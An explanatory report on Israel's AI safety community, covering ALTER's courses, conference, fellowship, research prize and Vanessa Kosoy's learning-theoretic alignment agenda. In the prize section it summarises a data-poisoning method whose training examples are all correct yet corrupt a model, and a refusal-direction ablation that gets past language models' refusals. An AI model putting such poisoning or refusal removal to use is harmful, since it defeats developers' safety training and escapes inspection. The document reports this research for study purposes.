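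Yovel Rom took an alignment course in 2022, possibly in the round that ALTER helped to start. He told EA Israel that he had also arranged a team for the course, partly to strengthen Israel's AI safety community. It is not publicly known whether he later moved into AI safety research, as he hoped to. David Manheim also led several discussion groups on AI policy and biosecurity in 2023 for BlueDot, the nonprofit behind the course. ALTER did not say whether any Israelis took part.

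At the co-working day, people with their own projects worked alongside each other in EA Israel's office. By mid-2023, ALTER and EA Israel were holding these sessions weekly. At the end of that year, ALTER gave no attendance figures for the sessions or an associated reading group, but it reported that several members had applied for outside funding to continue their work and at least one had received it.

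That person may have been Yona, whose grant began at about that time. If so, the reading group was probably Mentaleap, and the co-working day and Mentaleap have the same one known success. At the end of 2025, ALTER reported no co-working sessions, reading groups or courses. Its new prize is of little use to beginners because it rewards finished research.

### Kosoy's talk and Yudkowsky's visit

EA Israel advertised a beginners' talk by Vanessa Kosoy on existential risk from AI as non-technical and suitable for "your non-EA friends". The talk was also to cover how researchers were trying to solve the problem. Kosoy was then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit. The talk was in English, and the announcement gave the start time in both Israeli time and GMT, so it was probably online. The announcement has no year, and the organisers do not seem to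 have published attendance figures.

Yudkowsky's visit to Israel was aimed mainly at people who were already interested in AI safety. By mid-2023 ALTER had hosted a closed question-and-answer session with him for 20 people who were working on AI safety or thinking about it. A larger LessWrong meetup followed, but ALTER did not say how many people attended. The EA Israel community seems to have had only about a dozen members involved in AI safety, so the 20 probably included several who were still deciding whether to work on it. A closed session with such a well-known figure could strongly encourage someone in that position, but it could also put them off, since Yudkowsky is famously pessimistic about humanity's chances. ALTER did not report what any of the 20 did next.

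In its plans for 2023, EA Israel said it was giving less emphasis to one-off events because it was "not convinced" that they achieved much without a clear goal or request. It wanted to use events to launch projects and sub-groups. The organisers could have used a talk by Kosoy to recruit people for the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, for example, but there is no record of them connecting the two.

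### Did the groups change anyone's career?

The best testimony is a comment Bary Levy left on Yona's 2025 funding appeal. Levy had joined the group about three years earlier, after deciding to move into AI safety, and wrote that it helped Levy learn "incredibly quickly" and led to several research collaborations and work opportunities. Levy did not say whether any of these resulted in a job.

This is one person's account, in a place where supporters go to help a friend raise money, but it is still informative. Levy had chosen AI safety before joining Mentaleap, but the group may have helped Levy act on that choice by providing knowledgeable people to learn from. A group could do a lot of good this way without persuading anyone to enter the field, since many people who decide to change field never manage it.

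Amir Sarid, who wrote the early-exit paper, was still publishing with Yona in 2026, which suggests lasting involvement in research. But a paper does not show how its author earns a living or whether they would have written it anyway.

Better evidence would not be expensive to collect. Yona could ask each of Mentaleap's 40 or so early participants what work they did before joining, what they do now, and what they think they would have done without the group. If ten had moved into AI safety jobs and most of them credited Mentaleap, that would be an impressive result for a group run on $40,000 and volunteers' time. If the only ones in such jobs had already held them in 2022, the group would look more like a professional club. People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, so it would also help to follow up with anyone who applied for a conference travel grant and did not get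 one. ALTER could do the same for the course and for the 20 people who met Yudkowsky.

### Does Mentaleap still meet?

In a 2025 appeal, Yona asked for money to hire a part-time coordinator, hold meetings, buy computing time for research and send members to conferences. Yona warned that without the money, the group's promising research could slow or stall. There is no public account of how much the appeal raised or what happened after the earlier grant ran out.

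Some of the members have continued to work together. *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, by Yona, Sarid and colleagues including Gandelsman, appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They could have written the paper without the reading group, however, and there is no public record of a Mentaleap session since the appeal. The group may still be meeting, since it has never needed much publicity to fill a room.

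## How has ALTER tried to interest academics in alignment?

Reading groups mostly reach people who study AI safety in their spare time. ALTER has also tried to reach professional researchers through a conference in 2022, a fellowship in 2023 and an annual prize that began in 2025. Israeli academics have taken part, but mostly with work they were already doing. The only researcher ALTER has named as a recruit from the conference is Ram Rachum, its first AI safety fellow.

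### Why start with professors?

Before the conference, ALTER (2022) announced that it wanted to "introduce and promote AI safety research to Israeli academics and graduate students". It hoped to follow up with grants and other support, and to connect people with researchers abroad. It did not explain at length why it had chosen academics, but professors decide what their labs work on, and research students usually choose from those topics. A student who wants to work on alignment needs a supervisor who can judge the work and find money for it. A professor who takes up the subject can also train new students every few years, so recruiting a professor could matter more than recruiting an engineer.

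It is also hard to persuade professors to change research topics, because their grants and reputations depend on expertise that took years to build. It is much easier to persuade them that some of their existing work counts as AI safety, but they may then relabel that work without changing it.

### The 2022 conference

ALTER organised the conference with the Center for Humanities and AI, a joint centre of the Technion and the University of Haifa. It took place on 19 and 20 October 2022, with one day at each university. David Manheim ran it with Erez Firt, who has a doctorate in philosophy and was the centre's academic director.

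The invitation, AI Safety Israel Conference (2022), defined the subject broadly, mentioning AI systems that pursue badly specified objectives, repeat human biases or fail at critical moments. It added that more powerful systems might one day cause "catastrophes on a global scale". The organisers wanted to explore how existing work in several fields could help.

The talks in the AI Safety Israel Conference's *Program* (2022) fall into four groups:

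| Subject | Talks |
|---|---|
| Alignment and long-term risk | Fazl Barez's introduction to alignment; keynotes by Stuart Armstrong and Stuart Russell |
| Fairness and responsible AI | Veronika Bogina and Avital Shulner-Tal on teaching fairness and ethics; Tomer Simon on Microsoft's approach |
| Explaining AI decisions | Avi Rosenfeld on measuring explainability; Yotam Amitai on summarising how two AI agents disagree |
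| Cooperation between AI agents | Sarah Keren on how collaboration makes groups of agents more resilient |

The programme doesn't list titles for Armstrong's and Russell's talks, so their place in the table is a guess based on their biographies. Armstrong had worked on AI risk for over a decade. Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was focusing on AI's long-term relationship to humanity. He also held a public conversation with Yoav Shoham, a Stanford emeritus professor and co-founder of AI21 Labs, but the programme doesn't give its subject.

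Alignment therefore took up about three of the nearly eight hours of talks, or somewhat more if the conversation covered it. In mid-2023, ALTER wrote on the EA Forum that the conference had highlighted "AI Safety focused on existential-risk and global-catastrophic-risk". That fits the best-known speakers, but not most of the programme. ALTER was writing for effective altruists, who care most about catastrophes, while the invitation was for academics. A donor who read only ALTER's account would not have expected the first morning to open with an hour on fairness and ethics.

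Speakers from Israeli universities gave four of the eight talks. They described their topics as AI safety, but none of the four talks was about alignment. The organisers brought in famous speakers from abroad to talk about alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, who was already doing alignment research in Israel, was not on the programme.

ALTER called the conference a success and said it had identified "a number of people" in Israel interested in the field or already working in it. It did not publish an attendance figure. It hoped to hold more conferences and was still applying for money to run them (ALTER, 2024), but it does not seem to have held another. The grants it later announced were for AI policy work (ALTER, 2025).

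### Ram Rachum's fellowship

ALTER met Rachum through the conference and made him its first AI safety fellow in 2023. He worked with Israeli academics and researchers at Google DeepMind on cooperation and strategic deception among AI agents. He also helped organise a conference in London on "rebellion and disobedience in AI". Disobedience is an awkward subject for AI safety because people usually want AI systems to follow instructions but also want them to refuse harmful ones.

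Rachum's main paper from this period, *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), is about pecking orders. It starts from the game of Chicken, in which two agents meet and each decides whether to fight or yield. If both yield, they get nothing. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gains 5 points and the other loses 2. If both fight, each loses 10.

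Suppose an agent expects its opponent to fight with probability $p$. Fighting will earn it $5(1-p)-10p$ points on average, and yielding will earn it $-2p$. Fighting is therefore the better choice only when

$$5(1-p)-10p > -2p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \tfrac{5}{13} \approx 0.38.$$

This makes small chance differences grow. If one agent happens to fight a little more often, its opponent learns to yield, which makes fighting even more rewarding.

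The researchers trained 300 separate groups of six agents, pairing the agents at random in each round. An agent knew only which opponent it was facing. The groups settled into stable hierarchies in which one member of each pair dominated the other. There were 248 different hierarchies, and 231 of them were linear, with no loops in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If a coin toss had decided which agent dominated in each pair, about 2% would have been linear. When the researchers hid the opponents' identities, the hierarchies weakened.

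Newcomers could also learn an existing hierarchy. When the researchers put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the relationships that formed among the untrained four typically matched the old hierarchy in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

This could matter for safety because companies increasingly let AI agents work in groups, where they may develop habits that nobody designed. But the agents in the experiment were very simple and played one tiny game, so the result is weak evidence of how language models would behave. The experiment also did not study deception.

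The paper appeared as an extended abstract at AAMAS 2024, a leading conference on multi-agent systems. By the end of 2023 Rachum had finished the fellowship, and ALTER reported that he was looking for funding to continue as an affiliate. It is unclear whether he found any. ALTER did not mention Rachum or any new AI safety fellow in its late 2025 or mid-2026 updates.

### Which research makes AI safer?

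ALTER does not want to pay for work that mainly makes AI more powerful. In mid-2023 it said this was hard to judge for machine learning projects and called the problem a bottleneck. Manheim screened research plans himself but had "limited ability to make determinations", especially when the risks were not obvious. ALTER asked safety researchers elsewhere for informal advice and tried to give fellows mentors who understood the work better.

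Rachum's paper is a good example of the difficulty, although ALTER did not say that it had this project in mind. Rachum and colleagues "advocate using dominance hierarchies to improve the performance of artificial agents". On the last page they also suggest, without testing the idea, that people might find agents organised this way easier to understand and correct, because the agents' decisions would resemble human ones. A funder could reasonably describe the project as safety research or as a small step towards better teams of AI agents.

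The danger seems slight in this case, since a game for six simple agents will hardly speed up the leading AI companies. More practical work is harder to judge, because a screener has to estimate how much a result would help safety, how much it would help developers build stronger systems, and whether somebody else would soon have found it. Experienced alignment researchers are best able to make these estimates, but Israel had so few of them that ALTER was trying to recruit academics.

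Academic recruiting also makes the problem worse because a machine-learning professor can publish a method that improves performance more easily than one that only makes a system safer. A project that does both therefore tends to drift towards performance. A prize for finished papers avoids some of this because the judges can see what the researchers found and the work is often already public.

### The AI Safety Research Prize

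ALTER runs its annual prize jointly with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence, or IAAI. Entries for the first round were due by 31 December 2025. Three advisers did the final review: Reuth Mirsky, Sarah Keren and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Keren had spoken at the 2022 conference, and Mirsky had written the pecking-order paper with Rachum.

ALTER sponsors the prize, but neither it nor the association seems to have published the sum, detailed rules or the number of entries. By contrast, ALTER offered $50,000 in its separate prize for work on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. The number of entries would help show whether many Israeli researchers now think of their work as AI safety, since the three honoured papers could have been chosen from 50 entries or from only four.

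Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues won the 2025 prize for *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (2024). State space models read a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running memory. Developers use them as a cheaper alternative to transformers, the design behind most chatbots. The researchers trained a large "student" model to imitate a small "teacher". A student that large can match the teacher on every training example and still go badly wrong on longer sequences. Training usually finds a solution that also works on the longer sequences, a tendency called implicit bias.

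The paper explains why, and how to break it. Each part of the student's memory has a number, $a$, that controls how quickly it fades. In the simplified case that the researchers analysed, this number starts near zero and changes during training according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 a + \gamma_2 a^2 + \cdots$$

where the $\gamma$ terms depend on the training examples and the student's current errors. When $\gamma_0$ is tiny, growth depends on how large $a$ already is. A number that starts slightly ahead races away while the others stay near zero, which leaves the student with a simple memory like the teacher's. But a training example with a large value near its end can make $\gamma_0$ large. That pushes all the numbers in the same direction at once, and the student ends up with a complicated memory that fits the examples and fails on longer ones.

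Every answer in this training data is right. Anyone looking for sabotage would probably check for wrong answers and find none. The proof covers only one small teacher and a restricted student, but experiments also produced the effect in a working network that classifies photographs.

### Silenced Biases

One of the two honourable mentions went to *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a mistake in how researchers test language models for prejudice. The Technion announced the mention on 21 June (*Congratulations to Rom Himelstein and Amit Levi, Graduate Students in the Faculty*, 2026).

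Many tests use multiple-choice questions with an option such as "cannot be determined". Suppose a model gets 100 questions about which nationality is most likely to commit fraud. It declines to choose 98 times and names the same nationality the other two times. The model scores 98% if refusals count as fair, but 0% if only its answers count. With so few answers, neither result is good evidence of whether the model is biased. Himelstein and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 refused 98% of the time on one widely used test.

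They got around the refusals by changing the model's internal activity. They averaged that activity over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is a direction, $r$, associated with refusing. They then removed the part of the activity, $x$, that lies along it:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. They also tried simply subtracting $r$ at a single layer.

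Their benchmark has 4,800 questions, each with ten groups to choose from. One question is which of ten nationalities is most likely to "excel at being a healthcare scammer". A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave a usable answer to 18% of the questions before the change and 99% after it. A question counted as answered if any of several attempts succeeded, which inflates both figures.

The answers were far from even. A model choosing evenly would pick each group 10% of the time, but Llama 3.1 picked "American" as the best job candidate about 91% of the time (810% more often). A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model disproportionately linked Muslims with terrorism.

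The paper argues convincingly that a refusal is not evidence of an unbiased model. It is less clear how much the hidden preferences matter, because "Cannot be determined" is the correct answer to many of these questions, and a person who holds a stereotype but declines to act on it is behaving well. Himelstein and colleagues worry that the same biases could affect ordinary conversations in which the model does not refuse, but they did not test this.

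The change to the model may also have created some of the bias. To check, the researchers ran an existing test before and after the change and found similar bias scores. But refusals on ambiguous questions had fallen only from 73% to 69%, so the check is weak evidence about cases where the change makes a model answer nearly everything. When they removed the option to refuse, the altered model answered much more often and showed stronger biases. Refusals may have been masking those biases, or forcing the model to choose may have produced them.

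### A chatbot's security advice

*LISAA* (Cohen, Agmon and colleagues, 2024), from Ben-Gurion University, received the other honourable mention. It tested whether chatbots give safe advice when the danger is not spelled out. ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether people should update their passwords, but when asked how to stop a phone's reminders to do so, it explained how to turn them off without warning of the risk.

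The researchers put 100 such requests to 63 models. An answer got one point if it was unsafe, two if it was unsafe but included a warning, and three if it refused and explained the danger. Many models had medium or low scores, and smaller versions of a model did worse than larger ones. The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous chatbots are in general, because the researchers rewrote any request that all three of their trial models handled perfectly.

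### Does a broad meaning of "safety" help alignment?

The honoured papers deal with corrupted training data, prejudice and computer security. None is mainly about existential risk or AI systems escaping human control. If these topics count as AI safety, academics can speak at the conference and win the prize without moving closer to alignment.

The prize has probably not changed much so far, because both teams would almost certainly have written their papers without ALTER. Slutzky and colleagues released their paper in October 2024, about a year before ALTER announced the award. Himelstein and colleagues had support from two ordinary science funders, the Israel Science Foundation and the United States-Israel Binational Science Foundation.

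ALTER's defenders could reply that these subjects are closer to alignment than they sound. Slutzky's group studied why training leads to one solution when several fit the training data equally well. Alignment researchers worry about the same thing when they ask whether a model that behaves well in training has learned the right goal. The Technion group found that safety training can hide an unwanted tendency without removing it, and borrowed its method from interpretability researchers, including Neel Nanda. A student from either group could start on alignment with much less retraining than most engineers would need. A prize only for alignment might also have attracted very few entries in Israel.

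That is a good argument for inviting these people, but there is little sign that they have moved into alignment. Keren and Mirsky have stayed in touch with ALTER for years, which is useful, but both have mainly contributed expertise they already had. Rachum did take up a safety fellowship, though ALTER did not say what he had worked on before or whether he stayed in the field.

ALTER may do too little to support academics after they become interested in alignment. In 2022 it hoped to offer them grants and further support. By mid-2026, it was working mainly on policy and standards, and its stated hope for the prize was to make Israeli safety research "more visible". A professor who wanted to move into alignment after winning would still need a grant, for example to fund a doctoral student for four years, and probably a collaborator who knew the field.

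The prize has had only one round, and the next closes on 30 December 2026. The broad definition will have begun to work as ALTER intended if a lab honoured for work on bias or security enters again with a paper on alignment.

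## Why has mathematical alignment research been hard to staff?

Few people are able to take up Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which requires them to start something new, whereas ALTER's research prize rewards work that Israeli academics are already doing. Recruits must be able to prove original theorems, want a career in alignment and cope with limited supervision. ALTER's first hire for the agenda disappointed, the agenda's own prize attracted one entry, and a later recruit left the field. By 2025, lack of money was also limiting the work.

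### What the agenda tries to prove

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan towards goals. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she compared this with cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol is secure under certain assumptions, so its users only have to worry about whether those assumptions hold, such as whether their passwords are hard to guess. Kosoy hopes for similar proofs that an AI design is aligned. She thinks experiments alone can't give enough confidence, because without a theory it is hard to know whether the results will hold for very different systems.

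She starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the best expected result. No computer could run it. A real agent can consider only a limited set of hypotheses, and the truth is probably not among them, since the world is far more complicated than any agent in it. The problem is harder when there are other agents to predict. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, neither simulation ever finishes.

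Learning theorists call a problem "nonrealizable" when the true environment is not among the learner's hypotheses. They know much less about agents in this situation than about simpler prediction problems.

### Choosing when the odds are uncertain

Kosoy's main answer is infra-Bayesianism, which she developed with Alex Appel. An ordinary Bayesian agent settles on a single probability distribution and chooses the action with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions, $\Psi$, and judges each action by its average result under the least favourable one. It chooses the action $a$ that achieves

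$$\max_a \min_{P \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

where $r(a)$ is the reward.

Suppose a bet pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, while a sure option pays 0.4. The chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. An agent that assumes 0.5 expects to earn 0.5, so it takes the bet. An infra-Bayesian agent takes the sure option because the bet's expected value could be as low as 0.3. If it knew the coin was fair, it would consider only one probability distribution and would take the bet too.

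This approach allows a hypothesis to be true without describing the world completely. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities can describe how objects move when the robot pushes them, but people are harder to predict, and they may change their behaviour because of what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis can specify the physics and give only a range for how the people behave.

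### What a regret bound guarantees

Regret is the gap between what an agent earns and what it could have counted on earning if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R_T = T\,V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $V^*$ is the best worst-case value available in each round. In the coin example, $V^*$ is 0.4, so the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400. An agent that always takes the sure option has no regret. One that always bets earns only 300 if the coin is as bad as it could be, which is a regret of 100.

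A regret bound is a proven limit on regret that holds whichever hypothesis is true and whatever happens within the limits that hypothesis sets. If the bound for $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the agent loses at most 10 over 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. In the long run it does almost as well per round as an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start.

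By this standard, an agent that always takes the sure option counts as having no regret even if the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, when it forgoes 0.3 a round. Appel and Kosoy address this by requiring the agent to have low regret on every hypothesis that is true. If the agent also considers the hypothesis that heads comes up at least 65% of the time, the benchmark rises to 0.65, and the agent has to learn to bet.

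Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are a more serious problem. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and the agent can find out which only by opening one, no learning method can guarantee low regret. This is a gap in a theory meant to prevent catastrophes, and Kosoy lists it among the main unsolved problems. A regret bound also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the right reward. Kosoy has proposed a separate scheme for this, Physicalist Superimitation, in which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them, but it is still hypothetical.

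### Who can do this work?

The agenda combines several branches of mathematics and theoretical computer science. Kosoy's *Learning theoretic agenda reading list* includes technical papers on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, and work on the philosophy of decision-making. She does not require a degree but expects applicants to have proved "non-trivial original theorems". Typical candidates are doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. They must also be considering alignment as a long-term career, which probably rules out most people with the right training.

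Someone joining Kosoy's programme may need months of study before they can tell whether a problem is hard, already solved or not worth solving, whereas a security engineer can produce something in a weekend at an interpretability hackathon.

### The first hire and the prize

ALTER began looking for a mathematician in April 2022. ALTER's *[Closed] Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda* offered a remote job, open to people in most countries, with money from the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. ALTER hired someone, but by mid-2023 it was reporting that this had been "not as successful as hoped", without naming the person or explaining what had gone wrong. Kosoy planned to give future recruits more guidance and to hire people only once she understood what they intended to work on. ALTER also wanted a research manager but had no money for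 one.

In September 2022, ALTER also offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda by 1 October 2023. Kosoy's "foremost reason" for the prize was to find researchers to hire. An entry needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected definition with useful mathematical properties. Judges would score the finalists out of 16, and the main prize required at least 12 points.

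The contest received only one entry, which was not good enough to win. The standard was high, and a mathematician new to the subject might study for months and earn nothing. People who already knew the subject had a better chance, but there were few of them, and the rules excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported. One reader wrote that they were excited about the prize but "far from good enough" to contribute.

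The prize also depended on finding people who could work with little guidance. Kosoy promised contestants no mentoring, although she expected to comment on well-written proposals, and she considered it an advantage that the contest would identify such people. Her experience with the first hire, however, suggested that even a paid researcher needed more of her time.

### Many interested people, few researchers

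In late 2023, a new project in the United States hired Gergely Szucs, a mathematician with a doctorate from Stanford. ALTER reported that he was finishing work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, an attempt to describe the world without giving the agent's own viewpoint a special place. He hoped to work on regret bounds next. He also helped organise a recorded lecture series on learning theory for people who wanted to do research.

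Around the same time, ALTER invited people interested in mathematical alignment to fill in a form. Well over 100 did, and ALTER began putting some of them in touch with each other. The response shows that the subject could attract interest, but filling in a form takes only a few minutes, and ALTER did not say how many respondents had proved an original theorem.

Kosoy also began mentoring through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established alignment researchers. She lectured to its winter 2024 group and later posted the recordings on YouTube. Her scholars' projects were much more manageable than the prize work. A typical project explains an existing idea in the agenda more rigorously, perhaps with a few basic proofs. She has linked to five completed projects, a better result than the contest's. It is unclear how many of the scholars stayed with the agenda.

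In February 2025 Kosoy proposed her own three-month programme for two to four people, with stipends, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. Applicants would take a mathematics test. *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship* later carried a note that the programme would not happen that year because there was no money for it. She sent applicants to PIBBSS, another research fellowship, where she was mentoring one person by mid-2025.

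That summer ALTER announced that Szucs was leaving for interests "unrelated to mathematics or AI alignment", which left the team with two people.

### From ALTER to CORAL

The US project that hired Szucs was legally independent of ALTER, the Israeli association. Its fiscal sponsor was Ashgro, an established nonprofit that received and administered the project's money. The project seems to have used the same initials as the association, since it appears on a donation page as the *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*.

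ALTER said the project would pay for learning-theoretic work outside Israel. It did not explain why this required a separate body, but a US sponsor may have found it easier to receive American grants and employ people in the country. ALTER had struggled with Israeli banks and had trouble receiving some grants after FTX collapsed.

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, also awarded a contract for the work under its Safeguarded AI programme. The contract went to Ashgro, an American nonprofit that administered the project and subcontracted ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, to employ Kosoy in Israel. According to ALTER, she led the research and managed a team based in the United States.

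By mid-2025 the team had become a separate organisation, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). In an undated appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy listed herself and Appel as its members and asked for money to hire a third researcher, but raised none. She named three ways the plan could fail: they might not find a suitable person, the person might not be skilled enough, or the research might lead nowhere.

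CORAL may have found its third researcher anyway. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), a paper from October, lists CORAL as an affiliation for both authors. It is unclear whether Vinayak Pathak is a permanent employee or whether Appel was still on the team by then.

### What has the team proved?

The two-person team produced research that specialists take seriously. Appel presented the robot paper at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), a leading venue in the field. The paper extends an existing measure of how hard it is to learn to make good decisions. Under this measure, a problem is hard when the agent has to make many choices that neither earn a near-optimal reward nor help it work out which hypothesis is true.

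Appel and Kosoy had to change how the measure compares hypotheses. In the ordinary version, two hypotheses are hard to tell apart if their predictions are close. When hypotheses predict ranges of probabilities, the comparison is one-way. A coin whose chance of heads may vary from 0.3 to 0.7 can behave like one that stays between 0.4 and 0.6, but the second coin cannot always behave like the first.

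Using the new measure, they worked out which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows like some power of $T$ below one, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In one standard problem, the bound's growth improved from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring factors that depend on the size of the problem, that is a fall from 10,000 to 1,000. However, their method could take far too long to run.

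Kosoy and Pathak addressed this weakness for a restricted class of problems. The simplest version of their learner keeps a region of outcomes that it treats as possible and chooses the option whose worst outcome in that region is best. It repeats that option many times and averages the results. If the average falls outside the region, it enlarges the region. The region starts small, so the learner's choices are optimistic at first and become more cautious as the region grows. A refined version runs in a reasonable time, and its regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$.

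They also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which means there is probably no fast exact method for solving them. They called the paper "a small step" towards the efficient learners that alignment might need.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. The agent handles only simple problems in which each decision stands alone. It did better in the worst case than conventional agents, as expected, since it plans for the worst case. Fourteen of the paper's 15 authors were participants in a mentoring programme called SPAR, so it seems to be much easier to find people to program infra-Bayesian agents than to extend the mathematics behind them.

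### Would more researchers help?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme doesn't help much. Kosoy replied that her agenda has many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. Her list of research directions supports this, but the hiring record partly supports Soares. If newcomers need close guidance from Kosoy, only as many can work in parallel as she can supervise. A few additional experienced researchers might remove that limit by training others.

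Other readers ask what a particular piece of the mathematics has to do with alignment. Kosoy answers that any basic question about intelligent agents matters. She argues that an AI lacking some important aspect of intelligence probably can't protect humanity, and that one that has it without anyone understanding why is probably misaligned. This argument could justify studying almost anything about agents, but it doesn't help a small team choose which question to answer first.

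Pathak raised a more technical doubt before writing the 2026 paper with Kosoy. A learner can't simulate something more complex than itself, but Pathak was unsure when it would need to, since weather forecasters make useful predictions without tracking every molecule. Kosoy and Pathak's paper emphasises other agents, which can be as complex as the learner and, unlike air molecules, can anticipate what it will do.

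Kosoy is fairly optimistic that the agenda can solve alignment, but in 2023, with most of the work still ahead, she found it much harder to say whether the solution would come in time. She argues for continuing because even successful regulation of AI would only provide more time, and somebody would still have to solve the technical problem. That is a good reason for some people to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that this agenda is the best approach.

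### A programme begun in Israel that recruited abroad

The agenda's public recruiting was international from the start. The 2022 job was remote, the US project hired Szucs, and Kosoy found students through MATS and PIBBSS. This was sensible because few people anywhere can do the work. About one in 800 people in the world lives in Israel. Even if Israelis were ten times as likely as others to be interested in mathematical alignment, a worldwide list of 120 interested people would include only one or two Israelis.

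Recruiting abroad helped the research but did little to build an AI safety community in Israel. ALTER supported Kosoy, an Israeli researcher, for years, and Kosoy's job was the only one in alignment that Israel clearly gained.

Kosoy's position at the Technion may offer a better way to recruit locally. She is a doctoral student there in the group of Shay Moran, a learning theorist, and describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL as "one and the same". Another student could also combine the two without leaving mathematics or giving up an academic career, and would have a supervisor able to judge the proofs. Public sources do not mention anyone else at an Israeli university who has done so.

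## Why do few Israeli engineers and researchers move into alignment?

Only a handful of Israelis work full-time on alignment. Few people do in any country, but the number is small even relative to Israel's many AI specialists. The most likely reason is a lack of jobs. Israeli companies advertise thousands of openings for people who can build AI, but there are almost no alignment jobs in the country, and training for one usually means a large pay cut. Army service and war add problems that recruiters elsewhere rarely face.

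### How many Israelis work on alignment?

Nobody has published a count of the people working on alignment in Israel. Vanessa Kosoy is the only one whom public sources clearly show doing so full-time. David Manheim works on AI safety, but mainly on policy and standards. Itay Yona does interpretability research, but it is unclear whether that is a full-time job. The Israeli offices of foreign AI companies may employ others who have no contact with the community groups.

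Some better-known Israelis work for companies abroad. In CTech's *Mapping the leading Israeli talent shaping the next era of AI*, the venture investor Yonatan Mandelbaum names Boaz Barak, one of OpenAI's more senior safety researchers, and Ilya Sutskever, whose company SSI (Safe Superintelligence) also has staff in Israel. Mandelbaum also names the founders of Irregular and Attestable, which work with AI developers on safety and security. Not all of these people do alignment research, but Mandelbaum chose prominent names, so he probably left out other Israelis in the field.

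In 2022, 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people in the field worldwide. Israel's share by population would have been less than half a person then, and would be about four people now if the field has grown tenfold. By that standard, Israel has roughly as many people in the field as one would expect.

The number of Israelis moving into alignment looks even smaller beside the country's technology workforce. The Israel Innovation Authority's *More than 400,000 Employees in Israeli High-Tech in 2025* reports that 194,000 of the sector's employees work in research and development. The Aaron Institute at Reichman University defines the sector more broadly and counts 570,000 workers in total, according to Ynetnews' *Israel’s high-tech R&D jobs fall for first time, raising brain drain fears*. AI specialists made up 2.1% of Israel's LinkedIn members in 2025, the highest rate among the countries compared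 in Ynetnews' *Israel has the world’s densest AI talent pool*. Such figures generally count anyone whose job requires AI skills, which, according to the OECD's *LinkedIn data*, includes data scientists and machine-learning engineers. Most of these people build ordinary products and have never done research.

A better measure of the recruiting pool is the number of trained researchers. Fewer than 1,000 students a year finish advanced research degrees in computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics and similar fields in Israel, and 300 to 400 of them go into the AI industry, according to CTech's *Why AI’s greatest challenge isn’t chips, but people*. At that rate, ten years of graduates would total 3,000 to 4,000 people. If one in a hundred chose alignment instead, Israel would gain three or four researchers a year, which is more than it has clearly gained since ALTER began. Few Israeli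 researchers therefore move into alignment relative to the size of the AI workforce. Nobody seems to have calculated the same ratio for other countries with many AI specialists, so it is unknown whether Israel does worse than they do.

### What the move costs

The average tech job in Israel paid 35,156 shekels a month in September 2026, according to Central Bureau of Statistics figures in Globes' *Average wage in Israel up 4.9%* (2026). Stipends for people training in AI safety vary, so suppose that a programme pays $5,000 a month. A dollar was worth about 3.0 shekels at the end of June, according to the Bank of Israel's *Monetary Policy Report First Half of 2026* (2026). The stipend therefore comes to

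$$5{,}000 \times 3.0 = 15{,}000 \text{ shekels}, \qquad \frac{15{,}000}{35{,}156} \approx 43\%$$

of the average tech wage. An engineer on that wage would give up about 60,000 shekels ($20,000) during a three-month programme, or 242,000 shekels ($81,000) in a year. To match the wage, the stipend would have to be about $11,700 a month.

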